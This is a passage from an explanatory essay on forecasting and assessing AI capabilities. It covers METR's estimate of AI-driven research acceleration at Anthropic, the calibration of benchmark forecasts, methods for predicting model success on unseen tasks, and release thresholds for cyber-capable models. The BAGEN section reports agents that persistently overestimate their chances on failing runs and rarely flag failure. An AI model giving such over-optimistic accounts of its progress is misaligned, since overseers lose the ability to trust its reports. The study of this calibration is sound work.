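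The question also requires more than most benchmarks measure. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, answer difficult exam questions, write programs, and assemble a model car from instructions, so even one that excelled at mathematics could fail. Metaculus has a second question, about "weakly general" AI, which requires, among other things, passing a form of the Turing test from the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. Forecast dates for general AI therefore partly reflect expectations about robotics and about whether anyone will run the required tests.

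In 2025 Kokotajlo also moved his dates later, and sceptics took this as a concession. That November, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that artificial general intelligence would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He added that even Kokotajlo now doubted it would come this decade. Marcus had already bet on a related question with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage will pay $20,000 if AI cannot do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if it can. The bet makes financial sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%.

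A year after Marcus's post, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had again moved their forecast dates earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in August. In November the group forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The largest single reason was a report by METR.

### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

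METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR's staff had worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

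The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval does not account for every choice METR made in its analysis. Alternative choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. The difference may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

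Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, using a different method. Luisa Rodriguez, of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains that he attributes part of the rise to Claude Mythos, which came from a much larger training run. Larger runs tend to produce a one-off jump, and the remaining trend is less steep once Ord accounts for it.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that METR's conclusion did not rest mainly on the index, which was just the part Anthropic had not removed. Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only the weaker evidence and have to take the rest on trust. According to The Indian Express, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

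That trust has some basis. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of the models. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions uncertainty, as well as disagreements within the team about the result.

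METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). By that measure, real progress was five months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*. At the start of the year, the scenario's team had found progress slower than it predicted. The two findings are compatible because the earlier one covered test scores and other figures for 2025, while the later one covers the speed of research inside one company in late 2026.

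Several forecasters had expected much less:

| Forecaster | Forecast or judgement | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's version of his group's model | Less than 4% for an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more in November 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researcher | A speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 | For 2026 |
| Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | "Very unlikely" that AI made Anthropic's staff work as if four times as fast | April 2026 |

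Kokotajlo's forecast was the most aggressive in his group, so the others considered the result even less likely. thezvi reports Greenblatt's figures and adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong.

Greenblatt may have conceded too much. If the true overall speed-up is 1.3, the lower figure that METR would not find surprising, his range contains it. On Ord's figure of 1.4, the part due to AI would be about 1.3 (1.4 to the power 0.8), which is at the top of Greenblatt's range and far below the 1.7 that Kokotajlo's model gave a less than 4% chance. These forecasts look badly wrong if METR's central estimate is right, but reasonable if the lowest estimates are.

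Redwood's statement is harder to score because it was about April's models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* counted a fourfold speed-up only if AI was as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without any help from AI. The post tentatively put the median time until AI could replace a company's programmers at four years, or about 1.3 years if the fourfold speed-up proved real.

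In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argues that a speed-up of this size probably now exists. Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. They have to improve 2.5 times as fast if computing power used to contribute half as much as algorithms, and 3 times as fast if it contributed as much.

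Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, and that the rate of discovery r depends on labour L and computing power for experiments C as

r ∝ √(L × C)

If C stays the same, multiplying r by some factor requires multiplying labour, L, by the square of that factor. She assumes that r increases two to three times, so labour must increase four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she suggests that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers effectively about ten times as fast.

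Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. The agreement with Cotra's estimate is less impressive than it looks, because each step of Cotra's argument depends on a rough assumption and the staff's figure comes from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial had felt faster when they were actually slower.

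Anthropic had promised extra precautions once AI doubled the pace of progress. In August it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and when METR calculated the figure from the company's private data, it got 1.97. Anthropic's statement was literally true, but the uncertainty was far larger than the 0.03 gap between the figure and the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic first told investors that it might "imminently" meet the definition of dramatic acceleration, and said in a later filing that it had.

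None of this shows that models have improved twice as fast at ordinary work. The index covers tasks with checkable answers, and METR says the link to broader abilities is uncertain. The index could also miss progress, since models' mathematics scores did not accelerate much when the models began to solve famous open problems.

### Do experts underestimate progress?

Experts underestimated AI in most of the benchmark forecasts made in 2021 and 2022. One likely reason is that progress sped up. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of four measures of capability. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A forecaster who measured the older trend correctly and extended it would still have predicted too little progress.

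The choice of questions makes forecasters' tendency to underestimate progress look stronger than it is. Organisers prefer benchmarks that current models fail, because there is little to forecast once models have mastered one. A record score can never fall, and a record of 7% has a lot of room to rise, so large surprises are almost always upward. Errors in the forecasts for 2025 were smaller and went in both directions. Forecasters also overestimated progress on the misleading images in Steinhardt's contest. The collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed underestimated how well agents would do at engineering but were mostly right about research.

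A benchmark question resolves as soon as one model reaches the required score, whatever it costs to run. A question about an occupation also depends on prices, regulation, liability and whether customers accept the result. People can therefore underestimate what a model can do and still overestimate what it will change. This is only a tendency, and the revenue forecasts are an exception.

Famous failures are poor evidence about forecasters in general. If perfectly calibrated experts make 1,000 predictions with 90% confidence, about 100 will still fail, and a critic can quote only the ten most embarrassing. People repeat Hinton's remark about radiologists and LeCun's about the table because both predictions failed so clearly. Contests and panels are better evidence because the organisers fix the questions in advance and report the results for all of them.

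Some forecasts may never be scored. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various tasks by 2027. If AI does not match them by then, nobody will learn whether the answers were accurate. Other forecasts will resolve soon. For example, Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

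No group yet has a long enough record of forecasting language model capabilities to measure its calibration with any precision. Suppose a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance and 20% of them occur. A study would need about 85 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If the questions came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, it would need about 250. The 2022 tournament had four closely related questions on AI that came due by mid-2025. Superforecasters have long records in geopolitics, but the tournament suggests that their accuracy there did not carry over to AI.

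Metaculus has come closest to measuring the accuracy of these forecasts. In 2023 it reviewed several dozen resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found that its users' forecasts were better than a constant 50%. Those questions covered many topics besides model capabilities, and most had short deadlines, so the review provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of general AI. The most influential forecasts have the longest deadlines. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated in 2020 that AI that would transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did had a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Even if such AI appeared next year, that single outcome would not show whether her probabilities had been badly calibrated.

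## How can a capability assessment be better calibrated?

Anyone can check a claim about an existing model within days by giving the model tasks it has not attempted before, whereas nobody will be able to score forecasts of general AI for years. To make a claim that proves accurate, an assessor has to use test scores to estimate how likely the model is to succeed on new tasks. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of people.

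### From a score to an ability

An intelligence test shows only how many questions a person answered correctly, but the examiner wants to know about reasoning ability, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call such a trait a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is said to measure.

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a standard procedure from psychological testing to benchmarks. The assessor states the intended conclusion exactly, lists the assumptions it needs, looks for evidence for and against each one, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Stronger conclusions need more assumptions. Suppose a model scores 90% on a mathematics benchmark:

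| Conclusion | What the assessor also has to show |
|---|---|
| It would score about 90% on new questions from the same source | The model had not seen the questions, and they are a large enough random sample |
| It would score about 90% on other mathematics tests | Its score stays similar when the questions and the scoring rule change |
| It is good at mathematics | The tests cover what people mean by mathematics |
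| A firm should let it do the accounts | The decision allows for the cost of errors, treats people fairly and has no harmful side effects |

Sometimes a benchmark score supports only a weaker conclusion. Researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, with new pictures collected in the same way. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. An ImageNet score is therefore good evidence of which of two models classifies images better, but poor evidence of how many mistakes either will make on a different set of photographs.

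To conclude from failed attempts that something cannot be done, an assessor must also assume that the attempts had adequate data. In 2017 sociologists invited researchers to predict how 15-year-olds would fare, using a long-running survey of more than 4,200 families. They received 160 models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Such outcomes may still be predictable with better data, because the survey had about three times as many variables as families and missed relevant facts. Later interviews revealed, for example, that one girl's grades were better than predicted because she had strong support from outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded.

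Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept only that predictions from the data usually available will be poor. Claims that language models cannot do a task often go beyond their evidence in the same way. The failure of every tested model is evidence of a general limit only if the models were varied and had what they needed to succeed.

A test can also cover too little of an ability or measure something else along with it. A mathematics test without proofs leaves out much of mathematics, and one with long word problems also measures reading. To detect such faults, psychologists check whether scores on different tests of one ability correlate with each other, and less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities. This is harder with language models because researchers have no accepted theory of which abilities the models have.

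### Estimating abilities from many benchmarks

If several tests depend on the same ability, their scores should share a pattern, even if each test has its own leaked questions or wrong answers. Psychologists extract such patterns with factor analysis, which explains many scores by a few underlying factors. Kearns found a problem with applying it directly to language models. In data on 4,395 open models, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. This factor largely tracked the models' size but could easily be mistaken for general intelligence.

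Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly:

ability = w × log(size) + individual deviation

score = L × ability + error specific to the test

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The weights w describe how much each ability grows with size, and the weights L describe how much each test depends on each ability. The scores came from 19 groups of multiple-choice questions in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. With size included, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets the factors roughly as simple counting and parsing, reasoning with common sense, and keeping track of many steps, though these labels are guesses made after seeing the results.

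To test the method, Kearns hid one group of questions at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18 groups. He used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the hidden group to learn how those scores depended on the models' abilities, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. An assessor faces a similar task when they know how weaker models did and have to judge a stronger one.

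| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Earlier method, which does not allow for errors in individual tests | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The errors are on a scale based on the odds of a correct answer. Kearns's method predicted more accurately than model size alone on all 19 groups of questions, so scores on other tests clearly help. Its lead over the earlier method is much less certain. It was more accurate on only 12 of the 19 groups, the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of that difference comes from a single group of questions about sequences of events. The method also needs each model's size, which leading commercial developers mostly keep secret.

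### Predicting success on unseen tasks

People use capability assessments to make decisions about tasks outside the test, so the most direct way to check an assessment is to see how accurately it predicts performance on unseen tasks. An assessor with enough adjustable factors can explain almost any set of old scores, but the same factors may not predict new ones.

An average score poorly predicts whether a model will succeed at an individual task. DeepSeek R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. An assessor who gave it a 79.8% chance of answering each AIME question correctly would be well calibrated on that test, but would give the easiest and hardest questions the same chance. On another mathematics test, 79.8% might be wrong even as an average.

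Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated the questions as well as the models. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or understanding other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A story in which Sally looks for a marble where she left it, unaware that Anne has moved it, might get a 4 for understanding beliefs and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. Two scales measure other sources of difficulty, which are how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. A question with ten easy sums takes no more mathematical skill than a question with one, but it gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

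A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's. They then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. METR's time horizon is similar, but it uses task length instead of demand. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question requires 4.

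For the actual predictions, a standard statistical method learned from each model's successes and failures how the ratings affect its chances. The researchers measured how well it could tell successes from failures with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. They measured calibration by the average gap between predicted and actual success rates:

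| What the method had not seen | AUROC | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| The questions, though it knew the tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Entire tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Entire benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

These averages give more weight to the stronger models. On questions from known tasks, a language model trained to predict success from the text of each question did as well as the method based on ratings. Its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and it did much worse on new benchmarks. It needed 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model assessed, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the method based on ratings. These times exclude rating the questions and running the models on them.

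An AUROC of 0.75 is useful, but given one success and one failure, the method still ranks the failure above the success about a quarter of the time. Predictions for reasoning models lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks, probably in part because the collection had too few questions hard enough to make those models fail. The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, and few of the questions involved acting over many steps, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method would predict an agent's success at a week of work.

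The study has since appeared in Nature. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the 2025 preprint is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on questions from known tasks. If that is the source, the summary misdescribes an AUROC on known tasks as an accuracy on new ones. GPT-4o's AUROC on new tasks was 0.85. Microsoft also reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one, so a benchmark's name is a poor basis for predicting a model's score.

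### Can models predict their own success?

A model might also estimate its own chance of success before it starts. Yang and colleagues compare such an estimate with the model's expected accuracy, μ, the share of its answers that would be right if it answered the same question endlessly. They approximated μ with 100 answers per question. If sᵢ is the model's confidence about question i, the score is

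Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (sᵢ − μᵢ)²

The usual Brier score compares sᵢ with whether a single answer is right. A model that is right 60% of the time and estimates its chance of being right at 60% would average 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4), although its estimate is perfect. Under the new definition it scores 0. The difference is the variance in whether the model's answers are right.

The simplest method is to ask the model for the probability that it will answer a question correctly. Another is to ask whether it can answer the question and use the probability it assigns to the token "Yes". A third is to train a probe, a simple formula that estimates μ from the model's internal numbers after it processes the question. Running a probe takes less computation than generating a single token, but it requires access to those internal numbers and a set of questions with known success rates. Researchers can also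 use such a set to correct stated probabilities. If the model is right only 60% of the time when it states 90%, they can lower a stated 90% to 60%.

Yang and colleagues tested three small open models on seven sets of questions. These are some of the Brier scores:

| Model and test | Random number | Stated probability | Stated, then corrected | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.306 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
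| gpt-oss-20b, obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 0.301 | 0.189 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| Olmo-3-7B, trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.275 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3-8B, harder mathematics (AIME) | 0.280 | 0.409 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-8B, difficult science (GPQA) | 0.211 | 0.272 | 0.135 | 0.157 |

Asking the model worked very well for gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, but for Qwen3-8B it did worse than a random number on three of the seven sets. An assessor can't assume a method that works for one model will work for another.

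A random number is also too easy to beat. Someone who knew a model's average accuracy on a test and gave that figure for every question would always get a Brier score at least 0.083 better than the random one. On GPQA, this constant forecast for Qwen3-8B would score 0.128 or less, which is better than every method in the last row, even though those methods estimate each question separately.

Agents working on longer tasks have more information to use, because they can see how the work is progressing. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use this information. The researchers recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then replayed each run up to successive points. At each point, the same model had to estimate a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles,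 answering questions that required searching for information, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse.

All five models were too optimistic in all four settings, underestimating what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that failed, they still usually judged success possible after spending 60% of the budget, and predicted failure only in the last fifth. On the search questions, three of the five almost never identified a failing run. The model that completed the most tasks was not always the best forecaster. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most software repairs, at 72%, but gave a correct range only 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant completed 58% and gave a correct range 44% of the time.

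Some of these failures may reflect tight limits more than a lack of ability. For example, runs of the box-pushing puzzle failed if they used more than 2,500 tokens. The warnings were still useful. Stopping a run when the model declared it impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A company could therefore use an agent's warnings to save money, but it would be unwise to assume the work is going well just because the agent hasn't given a warning.

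### What a complete result contains

A reader can turn a test result into a probability only if the report describes how the test was done. Most of the errors described earlier would be easier to spot in a report with these parts:

| Part of the report | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Exact model, settings and date | Whether the result covers the model in use now |
| Source and number of tasks, and how the grader was checked | How far the score applies to other tasks, and its margin of error |
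| Harness, tools and instructions | Whether a better setup might raise the score |
| Scores at several token budgets | Whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out |
| Repeated runs of each task | How often the model succeeds every time, and not just once |
| Results on altered versions | Whether the model relied on having seen the tasks |
| People's results with the same information, tools and time | What "human level" means on these tasks |

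Such a report can be expensive. Suppose a tester has 200 tasks, each in an original and an altered version, and runs each version five times at each of three budgets. That makes 6,000 runs, or $60,000 at $10 each. If three people spend two hours on each original task at $80 an hour, the human comparison adds $96,000. The tester could instead run every task once and use the full set of conditions for only 40 of them, which would take 1,200 runs for those 40. But repeating runs does not make up for having few tasks. If a model scores 70% on 200 tasks, the margin of error for new tasks of the same kind is about 6 points either way. Running the same 200 again mostly reduces the part of that error that comes from the model's randomness.

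The claim that models cannot plan looks very different in this form. Corrêa and colleagues' results, extended in May 2026, support the following version:

*Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted 360 new PDDL tasks from eight published domains once each, without tools and with the provider's default token limit. It found valid plans for 68% of them (margin of error about 5 points) and for 64% when random strings replaced the names. The best classical planner solved 65%.*

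A claim about failure can take the same form, such as "Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of Schepanowski and Ling's 50 sliding-tile puzzles." Neither result includes a comparison with people, so neither supports a claim about human-level planning.

"Models have expert-level ability" also has to become a claim about one model and one task. From the experiment by Perrett and colleagues, an assessor could write:

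*GPT-5.2 Codex wrote 20 programs from a single prompt for a statistics competition that academic teams had entered ten years earlier. Eight came close to middle-ranking experts, nine did poorly and three did not run. The experts could test and revise their programs before submitting them, but the model's programs had apparently not been tested.*

An assessor can then give probabilities for results on tasks that the test did not cover. For example, they might give 95% to the claim that Gemini 3.1 Pro will solve at least 60% of another 360 tasks from the same eight domains, but only 60% to the claim that it will solve at least half of the tasks in a newly invented domain. These numbers are illustrative, but the second probability should be lower because the second claim also depends on the skill carrying over to the new domain. Someone can run both tests and score the assessor's predictions.

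### Probability and the threshold for action

Deciding what to do takes more than a good probability estimate. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat interpreting a score and acting on it as separate steps, each needing its own justification.

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to release a model that might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. If the model has the ability and the developer releases it without safeguards, the expected damage is $2 billion. If it lacks the ability, safeguards and a delay waste $20 million. Assume for now that the safeguards prevent all of the damage. If p is the probability that the model has the ability, precautions are worth taking when

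p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

so the threshold is

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 20 / 2,020 ≈ 1%

If there is a 5% probability that the model has the ability, releasing it without safeguards has an expected cost of $100 million, while taking precautions has an expected cost of $19 million. The developer should therefore take precautions even though the model probably lacks the ability. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the damage, the probability above which precautions are worth taking rises to about 2%. That is still below 5%, so the decision doesn't change.

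More testing can change the decision about safeguards. In the earlier example, 60% of models with an ability pass a test, along with 5% of those without it. One failure would lower the probability that a model has the ability from 5% to about 2.2%, still above the 1% threshold. Five independent failures, each with a different prompt, harness and budget, would lower it to about 0.07%, and the developer could then reasonably release the model without the safeguards.

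OpenAI faced such a decision in 2026. On 7 August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company "cannot rule out" that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as its first model at that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

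The company's decision to act in August, before it was sure, was consistent with the calculation above. If it had waited until it thought the Critical level was more likely than not, it would have applied a 50% threshold, which makes sense only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

"Cannot rule out" is a poor way to report a probability because it fits 2% as well as 60%. Nobody can score it, and outsiders can't tell how much the evidence changed between August and September. The phrase also doesn't give the threshold for acting. A company that restricts a model at 2% and one that waits until 40% could both use it. OpenAI could have published its probability that Astra had reached the Critical level and the probability at which it would impose controls. Outsiders could then have disputed the first with test results and the second with arguments about consequences.

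Keeping the probability estimate separate from the threshold for taking precautions also makes it easier to notice when someone adjusts the estimate to fit a decision. A developer that wants to release a model may be tempted to lower the estimate below the threshold, and a worried assessor may be tempted to raise it. An assessor who thinks the probability is 5%, and that the danger justifies precautions at 1%, can say both without claiming that the model is probably dangerous.
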